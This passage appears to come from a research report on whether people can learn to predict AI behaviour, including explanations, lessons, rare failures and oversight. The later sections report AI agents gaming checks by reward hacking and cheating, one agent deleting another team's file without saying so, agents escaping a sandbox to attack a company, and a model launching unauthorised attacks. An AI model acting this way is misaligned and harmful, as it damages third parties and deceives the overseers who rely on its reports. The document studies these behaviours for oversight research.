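Their experiment with grouped pictures did measure a more modest kind of transfer. Some people practised on groups of pictures and were tested minutes later on single pictures, with the same system and the same question. They scored about twice as well as people without feedback, so much of what they had learned carried over. But the change of format lowered their scores by almost 10 points compared with people who had practised on single pictures.

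In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, participants based their expectations of the scripted AI on the next task partly on how accurate they thought it had been on the previous one. Once the researchers accounted for that estimate, the AI's actual accuracy on the previous task made no difference to participants' expectations.

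## Whether explanations and lessons help people predict

People who see only what an AI system did have to work out for themselves which features of each case mattered. The system could help by explaining its answers, or a teacher could describe the kinds of cases it gets wrong. Accurate explanations or descriptions could teach people more than outcomes alone.

### Predicting the next answer from an explanation

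Researchers can test whether an explanation helps people predict a model by showing them the explanation and asking how the model will answer a slightly different question. This tests what Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, call counterfactual simulatability. Suppose a model answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. A reader will expect it to answer "yes" for penguins too. The explanation is false, but it still helps the reader predict the model if the model does answer that penguins can fly.

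But a sensible explanation can also lead people to the wrong prediction. The researchers asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT, a sandwich with bacon, in Casablanca. GPT-4 answered "yes" and explained that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people do not commonly eat pork. A reader of that explanation would expect GPT-4 to answer "yes" again when asked whether pork belly is hard to find there, but it answered "no".

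Chen and colleagues had language models write ten follow-up questions for each explanation of this kind. They dropped the questions that the explanation did not settle and calculated two measures from the rest:

precision = share of follow-up questions on which the model gives the answer people inferred
generality = 1 − average similarity between the follow-up questions

If people use an explanation to infer the model's answers to eight follow-up questions, and the model gives the inferred answer to six of them, the explanation's precision is 75%. "All birds can fly" is a more general explanation than "eagles have strong wings" because it applies to a wider range of questions.

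When an explanation from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 seemed to settle how the model would answer the next yes-or-no question, people's predictions were right about 80% of the time. This precision was unrelated to how factually correct and coherent people found the explanation, so readers can't spot misleading explanations by asking whether they make sense.

The 80% figure does not show how much the explanations helped. Someone who knew only that GPT-4 had answered "yes" about the sandwich might also have predicted "yes" about the pork belly. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes a fairer test, which collects one prediction before the explanation and another after it.

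### More confidence, little more accuracy

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran before-and-after tests with 32 students. The systems were small neural networks that judged whether film reviews were positive or whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. In one test, students studied 16 cases with the system's answers and predicted its answers to new cases. They then studied the same 16 cases with explanations added and predicted again.

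The researchers tested five kinds of explanation in 20 comparisons, and only two comparisons showed a clear benefit. Lists of the features that counted for or against an answer improved predictions about incomes by 11 percentage points. Showing the most similar case the system knew improved predictions about altered inputs by almost 10 points. Each estimate has a margin of error of about 9 points, and one such result in 20 would be expected by chance. The students' ratings of the explanations did not predict which ones would help. In the experiment by Chandrasekaran and colleagues, maps of the parts of a picture that the system attended to had not helped either.

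In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) tested whether GPT-4's plain-language explanations helped people predict its answers. The participants were 28 student volunteers, most of whom often used language models. They saw a yes-or-no question with GPT-4's answer, predicted its answer to a follow-up question, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They then repeated the task with GPT-4's explanation also shown. Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38, but accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

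| How the follow-up question differed | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Added background facts | 76% | 82% |
| Replaced a key word with a related one | 76% | 80% |
| Changed a word such as "all" to "some" | 82% | 84% |
| Reversed an assumption behind the question | 36% | 40% |
| Written freely by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| Written freely by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
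| Written freely by Llama-3.3 | 58% | 58% |

Each row covers 100 questions, so there were only about 15 more correct predictions in 700 with the explanations, which could be chance. Confidence rose much more, but no group repeated the task without explanations, so some of the rise may come from seeing the same question a second time.

Participants' comments suggest that an explanation helped when it stated a criterion that also decided the follow-up question, and was little use when the follow-up changed a condition the explanation had not covered. On questions with a reversed assumption, participants did worse than chance both times. Some explanations were persuasive but irrelevant. Hong and Roth give the example of one that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, which led a participant to change a correct prediction to the wrong one, that GPT-4 would judge police officers'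 work dangerous.

### What AI predictors get from the same kind of explanation

One possible reason for such small gains is that a model's explanations have little to do with its behavior. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) found evidence against this, using AI models as the predictors. In one task, a model judged whether a patient had heart disease and explained its answer. A second model then predicted how the first would judge a patient who differed in one or two details.

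Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, explanations improved the predictors' accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 points. The researchers also expressed the gain as a share of the possible improvement:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Gains here are measured as a share of the possible improvement, so an increase from 70% to 79% is 9 of a possible 30 points, or 30%. The AI predictors gained between 11% and 37%, while Hong and Roth's participants gained only about 5%. The tasks were different, so this comparison is rough, but it suggests that explanations can contain useful information that people fail to use. A model's own explanation helped predictors more than an explanation from another model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger, so some of the information must be specific to the model.

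However, AI predictors are a poor substitute for human ones. Hong and Roth also used AI judges, which could decline to guess, though this counted as a wrong answer. Explanations raised the weaker judge's accuracy by about 30 points, mostly because it guessed more often. When it did guess, the change in its accuracy ranged from a 5-point fall to a 12-point rise, depending on the kind of question and explanation. On questions people also answered, the AI judge made the same prediction as the person only about 60% of the time.

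Some explanations are also misleading. In the study by Mayne and colleagues, all five predictors were wrong for about 5 to 15% of the explanations they read, depending on the model. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course and killing four men, or swerving and killing four women. It stayed on course and explained that, with equal numbers, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. That gives good reason to doubt the stated principle, and someone who had read only the first explanation would have predicted the second answer wrongly.

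All these tests used questions with two possible answers. For longer replies, nobody can list every text that would fit an explanation, so *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) checks whether the reply contains the pieces of information that the explanation would lead a reader to expect. If the café chatbot explains that it criticised a plan because sales would not cover costs, a user might predict that its next review will include a break-even figure.

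### Lessons about where an AI fails

An explanation is about one answer, but a lesson can cover a whole kind of case. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, designed lessons for people working with an AI that answered questions about short passages. They simulated the AI so that it was always right on some topics, such as music or football, and always wrong on others. Each learner had nine lessons, which worked like this:

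1. A program chose a question that represented a group of similar ones.
2. The learner either answered it or pressed a button to let the AI answer, without seeing what the AI would say.
3. The learner saw the correct answer, the AI's answer and which of the two choices would have been better.
4. The learner saw two related questions, one on which the AI was right and one on which it was wrong, along with words typical of the group.
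5. The learner wrote down a rule about when to use the AI.

In an example from MIT News' *When should someone trust an AI assistant's predictions?*, the first question is which of two plants is native to more continents. The learner then sees that the AI is wrong about fruits but right about geology, and might write, "This AI is not good at predicting flowers."

The program's choice of questions was based on the assumption that learners apply each lesson to cases that are similar enough and otherwise follow their old habits. It added one lesson at a time, each time choosing the one that would prevent the most mistakes.

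After the lessons, participants answered 15 new questions without feedback, but with their own rules on the screen. Of the 50 people who took the lessons, 25 wrote accurate rules. Another 14 wrote rules that were too broad, too narrow or about the wrong feature, for example that the AI was good at questions about "people" when it was good only at questions about musicians. The other 11 wrote something irrelevant. The table gives scores from 0 to 100 for how closely the words of an answer matched the correct answer.

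| Group | All questions | Questions they answered themselves | Questions they left to the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taught, accurate rules (25 people) | 62.8 | 73.9 | 53.4 |
| Taught, inaccurate rules (25 people) | 53.5 | 60.6 | 50.0 |
| Everyone taught (50 people) | 58.2 | 67.6 | 50.7 |
| Untaught, but saw the AI's answers (50 people) | 57.6 | 57.6 | 57.8 |

People with accurate rules scored nine points more than those without, but this does not show that the rules helped them. Someone who reads passages carefully will probably both write better rules and answer more questions correctly. As a group, the taught participants scored almost the same as the untaught ones, as one would expect if the lessons only showed who was a careful reader. But the untaught participants saw the AI's answers, so the lessons may have helped the taught participants enough to make up for not seeing them. A group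 given neither lessons nor answers would have settled the question, but the experiment did not include one.

The last column is the closest to failure prediction, because taught participants had to decide whether to use the AI before seeing its answer. The AI was right on 7 of the 15 questions, so people who used it on random questions would have scored about 47. People with accurate rules scored 53.4, with a margin of error of 6.7 points, so they may have done no better than chance. They would have scored close to 100 if they had used the AI only on topics it was good at. Mozannar and colleagues note that these people often did not follow their own rules, and MIT News reports that the researchers could not explain why.

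The experiment gives better evidence about how to teach. A third group of 50 also practised on nine questions, got feedback and wrote down what they had learned. But the researchers chose their questions by a different method and did not show them the contrasting cases or the descriptions of each group. In this third group, 14 people wrote accurate rules, compared with 25 in the main group. Because the researchers assigned people to the groups at random, differences in carefulness are unlikely to explain the gap. The contrasts, the choice of questions or both probably helped people find the pattern.

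Real systems rarely show a pattern this clean. The researchers used a simulated system partly because they had examined one of the best real systems for the task and found only a few small groups of questions on which it failed.

### Rules found by a program

Since so many learners failed to find the rules, a teacher could state them instead. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, wrote a program to find such rules. It used records of how well untrained people did alone and when they chose to use the AI. From these, it looked for groups of similar cases in which people made the wrong choice about whether to use the AI. A language model described each group in words, and the program corrected the description by comparing it with similar cases outside the group. For a set of pictures containing apples, this changed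 "fruit" to "apple".

The researchers tested lessons based on these rules in two tasks. In the first, people looked for traffic lights in blurred photographs with the help of an image-recognition system. In the second, they answered exam questions with the help of GPT-3.5.

| Condition | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| Person with AI, no lesson | 77.2% | 75.0% |
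| Person with AI, after the lesson | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| Person with AI, shown the rules' advice for each case but no lesson | 81.4% | 69.8% |

The lesson clearly improved results only for the traffic lights, where people reached 82.6%. With a lesson built on groups found by an older method, they reached 80.4%, and the difference could be due to chance. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from practising on blurred photographs rather than from the rules.

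Mozannar and colleagues suggest that the lesson did not help with the exam questions because GPT-3.5 was so much better at them than people were, and because it often already expressed uncertainty in its explanations. Stringham and colleagues suspect that the rules were also inaccurate. They took subjects on which GPT-3.5 was known to be weak and rated, from 1 to 5, how well automatically generated descriptions matched those subjects. For mathematics, the 2023 program scored 2.4. A much simpler method, giving GPT-4o all the wrong answers and asking what they had in common, scored 4.5. This method might have produced a better lesson, but the researchers did not test its descriptions on learners.

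### Courses in AI literacy

Lessons about one model's weaknesses go out of date when a company replaces that model. Schools more often teach AI literacy, which includes how AI systems work, what their limits are and how to use them well. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly gave 36 Estonian school students either a brief introduction to ChatGPT or a longer text that also explained how it works and where it goes wrong. The students then decided whether to accept ChatGPT's solutions to eight mathematics puzzles. Four of the solutions were wrong.

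| | Brief introduction | Longer text |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted correct solutions | 80.9% | 63.2% |
| Accepted wrong solutions | 55.9% | 48.7% |

Only the fall in the first row is statistically significant. The difference between the rows, which shows how well students told correct solutions from wrong ones, shrank from 25 points to about 14. With so few students, this is weak evidence that the text did harm, but there is no sign that it made them better at telling the solutions apart. It seems to have made them more suspicious of everything, understandably, since knowing that ChatGPT makes mistakes does not help a student find them. Puppart and Aru cite an earlier experiment in which a short text did reduce over-reliance. That text warned people that the AI did worse on unfamiliar data, so it at least described when to be careful.

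*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) combined lessons with practice. In a two-hour workshop at a French school, pupils aged about 13 to 15 learned how language models work and fail. They then predicted whether a given prompt would get a satisfactory answer, tried it on a chatbot, judged the result and improved the prompt if necessary. Two days later, 116 pupils (76 who had attended the workshop and 40 who had not) worked on six science problems with a chatbot's help. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of the prompts left out important information.

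Pupils who had attended accepted 51.5% of the incomplete prompts, while the others accepted 66.7%. Both groups accepted the complete prompts about equally often. After accepting an incomplete prompt, pupils who had attended asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the others. They also judged the chatbot's answers more accurately and scored slightly higher on the problems (11.38 against 10.29 out of 20).

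This study comes closer than the laboratory experiments to testing whether practice at predicting a chatbot lasts and transfers, because the pupils had practised on other subjects. But the test did not require predictions. The nearest measure is how well pupils distinguished complete prompts from incomplete ones, and the workshop group's advantage on this was not statistically significant. Clerc and colleagues think the workshop mainly made pupils more ready to act when they noticed a problem. The groups may also have differed in other ways, because whole classes were assigned rather than individuals and 27 pupils who had attended the workshop missed the test.

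Surveys of how much people feel they have learned are less informative. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), 141 people did an exercise in which they played a language model in training. Their ratings of their own AI literacy were higher than those in a control group of 133 (55.2 against 51.4), but trust in AI fell by about the same amount in both groups. The French pupils' answers to a questionnaire about AI did not correlate with their scores on the science problems.

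### Information or reassurance

Lessons about a model's weak areas can help people distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones if the descriptions are accurate. Contrasting cases seem to help people learn where a weak area ends, though they may still ignore what they have learned. General warnings about AI do not help people identify which answers to doubt. They can make an overconfident person more cautious, but that person will also reject good answers.

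A model's explanations contain information about what the model will do next, and AI predictors can use it, but the people in Hong and Roth's study gained far more confidence than accuracy. The trait scores that Karny and colleagues displayed improved people's accuracy a little but didn't raise their confidence. Someone who wants to know whether a chatbot's explanations are helping can write down a prediction before and after reading each one, then compare both predictions with what the chatbot does.

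## Which behaviour practice cannot teach

People can learn from comparing their predictions with a chatbot's behaviour only if that behaviour follows a pattern they can find. Popowski and colleagues studied which patterns people find by asking them to predict the behaviour of social media algorithms that each ranked political posts by a different rule.

### Rules that people can find

The researchers built 25 ranking algorithms and assigned about 50 people to each, without telling them its rule. Participants first spent at least a minute studying a feed that had very high-ranked posts at the top and very low-ranked posts at the bottom. They then practised on ten pairs of posts. For each pair, they picked the post they thought the algorithm would rank higher and learned whether they were right. The test had 30 more pairs and no feedback.

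According to the researchers' theory, people can predict an algorithm if, and only if, its rule meets three conditions. The rule must be available, meaning it comes easily to mind. It must be compact, meaning people can grasp it as a single idea. And it must be aligned, meaning the algorithm applies the idea as the person would. In AI research, "alignment" usually means giving AI systems the right goals, but it doesn't have that meaning here.

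| What the algorithm ranks posts by | Condition it fails |
|---|---|
| Likes, date, severe toxicity, factual tone or writing quality (five algorithms) | None |
| Share of punctuation marks that are commas | Available |
| Likes minus twenty times retweets, divided by views | Compact |
| Likes, with random noise added | Aligned |

On average, people were right 85% of the time about the five algorithms that met all three conditions and 54% of the time about the other twenty, where guessing would give 50%. People were right 79.6% of the time about even the hardest of the five, compared with 61.6% for the easiest of the twenty.

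The complexity of the program mattered much less than the familiarity of the idea. GPT-4o rated the posts for factual tone and writing quality, and people predicted those rankings at least about 80% of the time. They did little better than chance when the rule was to count commas, which takes only a few lines of code.

Finding the rule was harder than applying it. Participants described how they thought their algorithm worked, and two researchers rated how well each description matched the real rule. People whose description matched completely were right 97.5% of the time, compared with 55% for those whose description was completely wrong. Only eight of the roughly 1,000 people with the harder algorithms came close to the real rule.

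Feedback sometimes led people further from the answer. When a practice question contradicted their first idea, many kept the idea and added another factor. One participant first thought that the time of posting mattered, got a few questions wrong, and decided that replies, retweets and likes must count as well. Such a theory is hard to disprove, because some mix of the factors will fit almost any result. Among people whose algorithm ignored likes, views and similar numbers, 44% believed that it used them.

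Participants could also score well without finding the rule. One put the post with fewer words on top and was right 87% of the time, although her algorithm used likes, retweets and views. Two others scored almost perfectly by ranking posts that were 15 to 17 days old lower, although their algorithm counted first-person pronouns. These shortcuts worked because of accidental patterns in the posts the researchers had collected, and would probably fail on a new collection.

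### Does "aligned" just mean "predictable"?

The third condition is nearly circular. If someone has the right idea and the algorithm applies it exactly as they would, their predictions will be right by definition. Popowski and colleagues write that the conclusion follows "by construction". The failures of alignment are also partly unsurprising, because the researchers produced several of them by adding random noise, which nobody can predict.

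The other two conditions make the theory more informative. People and computers count commas the same way, so the comma rule is perfectly aligned, and anyone who knew the rule could apply it. People still failed to predict it, which is evidence about what they notice.

Popowski and colleagues suggest measuring alignment by asking people to judge posts by the algorithm's intended idea, such as how caring each post is, and checking how often their judgements match the algorithm's. Researchers could use the rate of agreement to forecast how well other people, who don't know the idea, will predict the rankings. In their experiment, Popowski and colleagues classified the algorithms by their own judgement. They also chose clear-cut cases, some of them contrived, which may have widened the gap between predictable and unpredictable algorithms. They expect many real algorithms to fall between the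 two.

The experiment can't show how much practice helped, because all 1,250 participants practised with feedback. Some may have recognised the rule from the feed alone. It also doesn't show the limit of what practice can do, since ten questions are very few and someone who saw 500 might eventually notice the commas. But the questions were unusually easy, because each one paired a post from the top eighth of the ranking with one from the bottom eighth. Two posts from the middle would have been harder to tell apart.

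Simply telling people the rule fixes some of these failures. A person who would never discover the comma rule can learn it from one sentence, and a person who can't guess a complicated formula can apply it with a calculator once they know it.

Most users of the café chatbot would think of the rule "it criticises plans that lose money". The rule "it is gentler with people who mention a sick parent" is easy to understand but unlikely to occur to them, so they might read dozens of replies without noticing it. The theory covers only this kind of output prediction. Popowski and colleagues say that predicting a system's errors has different requirements, because people may need to know what the system does when it fails to achieve its aim.

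### Failures too rare to meet in practice

Even an obvious pattern can't teach anyone anything if it never appears during practice. If a system fails in a share p of runs, and the runs are independent, then:

chance of seeing no failures in n runs = (1 − p)ⁿ

If a failure happens once in 1,000 runs, about 95% of learners would not see it in 50 practice runs (0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.95).

The same formula can be used to estimate how high the failure rate could still be after a learner sees no failures in n runs. The usual upper limit is the failure rate p that would give only a 5% chance of seeing no failures in that many runs. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ to 0.05 and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

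| Runs without a failure | Failure rate could still be as high as | Chance of missing a 1-in-1,000 failure |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% | 95% |
| 300 | 1% | 74% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 37% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |

After 50 clean runs, a learner can rule out only failure rates above about 6%. That may not reassure an operator, because a café chatbot that answers 200 people a day would produce a 1-in-1,000 failure about once every five days.

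Scoring forecasts doesn't help much with learning to predict rare failures. If the true failure rate is 0.1%, a learner who always forecasts 0% has an expected Brier score only 0.000001 worse than one who forecasts 0.1%. Under log loss, the first learner would receive an infinite penalty, but only when a failure occurred.

A trainer can make up for the shortage of failures by collecting them from thousands of runs and putting many of them into the practice set. Learners can then discover which signs go with failure, but they will greatly overestimate the chance of failure in ordinary use. Suppose half the practice cases are failures, and a certain warning sign is nine times as common in failures as in successes. In practice, a case with the sign has a 90% chance of failure. If only 1% of real cases are failures, the odds of failure with the sign are 9 to 99, or about an 8% chance. The learners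 would still rank cases correctly, but someone would have to tell them the real failure rate and how to adjust for it.

### How often AI agents cheat

Failure rates differ widely between AI systems, as cheating by agents shows. The safety-testing company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It includes a test of reward hacking, in which an agent passes the check on its work but does the job improperly or breaks a rule along the way. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

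The tracker gives the share of runs in which each model cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The last two columns of the table apply the earlier formula to 50 practice runs, as if each model's chance of cheating were its average rate in every run.

| Model | Runs with cheating | Expected cases in 50 runs | Chance of seeing none |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 0.4 | 67% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 2 | 12% |
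| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 4 | 1.5% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | 9 | almost zero |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 25 | almost zero |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 31 | almost zero |

Anyone who practised with Gemini 3.8 Flash would soon learn to expect cheating. Two thirds of the people who practised with GPT-6.2 Astra would see no cheating, and most of the others would see only one case, which is hardly enough to learn what triggers it.

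Even the professional test leaves the low rates quite uncertain. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, but Faisal gives a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. If one learner forecasts 2% and another forecasts 7%, we can't tell from Gray Swan's data which is closer to the true rate.

The same average over 25 scenarios can also describe very different behaviour. A model that always cheats in one scenario and never in the other 24 has an average of 4%, and so does a model that cheats in 4% of runs in every scenario. Someone who knows about the one bad scenario can predict the first model perfectly, but the best anyone can do for the second is to predict a 4% chance of cheating in each run. A learner whose practice leaves out the bad scenario will conclude that the first model never cheats. Gray Swan also publishes the results for each environment, which are more useful to learners than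 the average.

Other experiments confirm that an agent's situation can greatly affect its behaviour. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents, based on six leading models. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing that a teammate had cheated and had the work accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

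A person who had practised only with agents working alone would badly mispredict how the same agents behave in a team. But a teammate's cheating is an excellent cue that an agent will cheat. The difference, 44% against 2%, is so large that a learner who could see the shared record and knew to look at it would not need many cases to learn the connection. So whether practice can teach people to foresee this cheating depends on whether it includes teams.

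Some failures involve conditions that nobody would think to include in practice exercises. In July 2026, according to Faisal, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their isolated environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board. Practice at predicting a single agent would not have prepared anyone for that.

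### When the model changes

What people learn about one version of a model may be wrong for the next. Faisal reports that Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and Opus 5.5 in 4.1%. A user who had learned to expect cheating in one run out of seven would be too suspicious of Opus 5.5.

Updates can also make behaviour worse. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested whether models would launch unauthorised attacks when asked only to complete a cybersecurity evaluation. GPT-6 Astra did so more often than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 (*GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026). People who had learned what to expect from the earlier models would have trusted GPT-6 Astra too much.

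Users may take a long time to notice such a change. Suppose someone watches ten runs of a model that cheats 4.1% of the time, then ten runs of an update that cheats 14.1% of the time. They have only a 64% chance of seeing more cheating after the update. They have about a one in four chance of seeing the same amount, and a one in ten chance of seeing less. With 50 runs of each version, the chance of seeing more rises to about 94%, provided the user recognises cheating.

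An update can do harm even if it makes a system more accurate. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues showed this in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), which dealt with systems that sort cases into categories, not with chatbots. Users learn where a system is reliable, and a new version can be better overall but make mistakes in cases where the old one was right. The researchers measured how well an update fits what users have learned:

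compatibility = cases that both versions get right / cases that the old version got right

Suppose an AI gets 80 out of 100 kinds of case right. A user has learned exactly which ones and handles the other 20 alone without mistakes, so together they get everything right. An update then fixes 15 of the 20 kinds the AI got wrong but introduces errors in 10 that it used to get right. The AI's accuracy rises from 80% to 85%. It still gets 70 of the original 80 right, so the update's compatibility is 87.5%. But the user still trusts the AI on all 80, so the pair's accuracy falls from 100% to 90%. The 15 fixes make no difference because the user still handles those cases alone.

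In this example, the people who had learned the most about the old version would be the worst prepared for the new one. A user who had learned nothing and let the AI make every decision would gain five points from the update. It is less clear how quickly people relearn after an update. Many people in Li and Steyvers' experiment still had not reversed their reading of an AI's confidence after seeing 50 results, but they were giving up a lifelong assumption, which may be harder than giving up something learned last month.

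### Instructions, conversations and tests

A model's behaviour can also change when only its prompt changes. *Quickly assessing reward hacking like behavior in LLMs*, which tested older models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, found that simple changes to the prompt considerably affected how much the models cheated. It also found that o3 often cheated when its instructions told it not to. A learner therefore can't assume that a model will follow a new instruction in its system prompt, or that a small change of wording won't affect its behaviour.

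An AI system's behaviour also depends on what happened earlier in a conversation or job. In one of Vaid's experiments, agents moved on to a new problem with an empty record, so they could no longer see any teammate's cheating. Of those that had previously seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on the new problem, compared with 32% of those that had previously seen an empty record. Someone who looked only at the new problem could not tell the two groups apart. They would need to know what each agent had already seen, which in a long job may be more than anyone has time to read.

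People usually practise in a test environment, which may differ from real use in ways that change the results. For example, AISI used language models to simulate everything that GPT-6 Astra encountered, and switched off the filters that normally block unauthorised attacks. This was a sensible way to see what the model would attempt without putting anyone at risk. But someone who learned from those runs would expect more successful attacks than users of the released product would see, and those users might not realise how often the model tries.

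Developers also treat this difference as a problem. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety document, has a section on forecasting misbehaviour by simulating deployment, using records of how its staff use the company's coding tool, Codex. Practising on realistic records like these should prepare users better than practising on artificial puzzles, but only if their work resembles that of OpenAI's staff.

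When a model cheats, the feedback people learn from can be misleading. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations, and warns that a model may appear to have completed a difficult task when it has exploited the task or its environment. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, all five models in a set of cybersecurity tests tried to get around the rules.

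Suppose an agent really solves 60% of tasks and cheats its way past the automatic check on another 14%. A learner who sees the results of the check will count 74% as successes. With practice, the learner will predict the check accurately and their Brier score will improve, but they will still overestimate the agent's real success rate by 14 percentage points. More practice can't correct this error unless someone examines how the agent got its results.

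### Newer models may be more consistent

The most capable models may be easier to predict in one respect, because their answers to related questions are more consistent with each other. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tested this with three tasks. Models judged whether real patients from a US health survey should be tested for chronic kidney disease. They also read transcripts of Werewolf, a game of hidden roles, and judged whether a given player was the werewolf. Finally, they predicted which of two versions of a social science experiment would produce the higher result.

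The researchers asked the model 16 questions about each of 500 cases per task. Some were about how likely something was, for instance that the patient had the disease. Others required a decision, often with instructions about when to say yes. These instructions could be given in different forms that ought to lead to the same decision. For example, telling a model to order the test if the chance of disease is above one third is equivalent to telling it that missing a sick patient is twice as bad as testing a healthy one.

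Smolin and Wilder then checked whether a single number per case could account for all these answers. They call this number, z, the model's degree of belief, and estimate it from some of the answers in order to predict the others. For decisions with a threshold τ, such as one third, one version of their formula is:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = α + β × [ln(z / (1 − z)) − ln(τ / (1 − τ))]

P is the chance that the model says yes, α is its general tendency to say yes, and β is how strictly its decisions follow its belief. Suppose the model's belief that a patient is ill is 40%, the threshold for ordering a test is one third, and α is zero. The model should order the test, because 40% is above the threshold. It does so only 57% of the time if β is 1, but 81% of the time if β is 5. A good estimate of the model's belief is therefore more useful for predicting its decisions when β is higher.

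For the most capable models, the program put pairs of cases in the right order 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its predictions also explained 60 to 90% of the variation in the answers. Weaker models were much less predictable, and their decisions followed their estimated beliefs only loosely.

What the program learned also transferred, which is unusual in this field. Smolin and Wilder trained it on two of the three tasks and tested it on the third. In a separate test, they held back one way of phrasing the instructions. With the most capable models, the program still explained about 60 to 80% of the variation in the decisions, but its accuracy fell considerably with weaker ones.

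People might be able to use this consistency without statistics. The researchers found that the probability a capable model states in words is a fairly good measure of its underlying belief. A doctor could ask the model how likely it is that a patient has kidney disease, then predict whether it would recommend a test under various rules. But the predictor in this study was a program that had learned from hundreds of cases, and nobody has shown that people would do as well. Every question also had only two possible states of the world, which made the tasks much simpler than giving advice about a café.

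Smolin and Wilder also found that a model's beliefs change noticeably while it reasons. Two runs of the same model on the same patient can reach different beliefs, so an estimate from one run may not fit the other.

Consistency helps with predicting outputs much more than with predicting failures. A model that wrongly classifies a healthy patient as ill will consistently recommend the test, and an observer can predict the recommendation without knowing it is a mistake. Failures may get harder to predict as models improve, because the remaining ones are rarer and, like GPT-4o's mistakes in school mathematics, may have less in common. Someone who practises with a very capable model could become quite good at predicting its everyday decisions and still be unable to predict when it will cheat.

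## What trained prediction adds to oversight by non-experts

An overseer who can predict an AI system's everyday decisions but not its rare failures can still do part of the job well. Oversight includes deciding which work to give the system, choosing which outputs to check, noticing odd behaviour and judging a system from its written instructions. These tasks all involve some prediction, but most also require recognising a mistake when one appears, which is a different skill.

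| Task | What the overseer must predict | What the overseer must recognise |
|---|---|---|
| Delegating work | Which kinds of task the system will do worse than a person | Little at this stage |
| Choosing outputs to check | Which outputs are more likely to be faulty | Whether a checked output is faulty |
| Noticing odd behaviour | What the system normally does | Whether a departure from this matters |
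| Judging written instructions | How the system will behave under them | Whether test outputs match the intention |

### Deciding what to delegate

Delegation requires predicting failures, but rough predictions are often enough. For example, a person might get 90% of questions right in subjects they know and 50% in other subjects, while an AI gets 75% right in both. If the questions are split evenly between the two kinds, the person alone scores 70% and the AI alone scores 75%. If the person answers the familiar questions and delegates the rest, the combined score is 82.5%, and the person doesn't need to predict whether any particular AI answer will be wrong.

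Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, suspect that this simple rule partly explains an encouraging 2022 result. Bowman and colleagues found that people working with a language model outperformed both the model alone and people working without it. In that experiment, people who had more than one exchange with the model about a factual question were less likely to answer it correctly, so careful questioning of the model probably did not explain the combined success. The rule becomes less useful as models improve. In the example, it stops helping once the AI is right 90% of the time in the subjects the person knows.

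In a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, Vaccaro and colleagues (2024, cited in Recchia and colleagues) found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better at the task, but to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. This is discouraging for non-experts who oversee a capable model in an unfamiliar subject.

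### Choosing which outputs to check

Prediction helps most when there are too many outputs to check. Suppose a chatbot writes 1,000 replies, 50 of them faulty, and the overseer has time to check 100. A random 100 will include five faulty replies on average. After training, the overseer flags 60% of the faulty replies and 20% of the sound ones, which makes 30 faulty and 190 sound replies. If she checks 100 of these 220 at random:

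faults found = 100 × 30/220 ≈ 14

That is nearly three times as many as with random checks, but 36 faulty replies still reach users. She flagged about 16 of them but had no time to check them, and she did not flag the other 20. The table shows how the result depends on her skill.

| How the overseer chooses 100 replies | Faults found | Faults missed |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 5 | 45 |
| Flags 40% of faulty and 20% of sound replies | 10 | 40 |
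| Flags 60% of faulty and 20% of sound replies | 14 | 36 |
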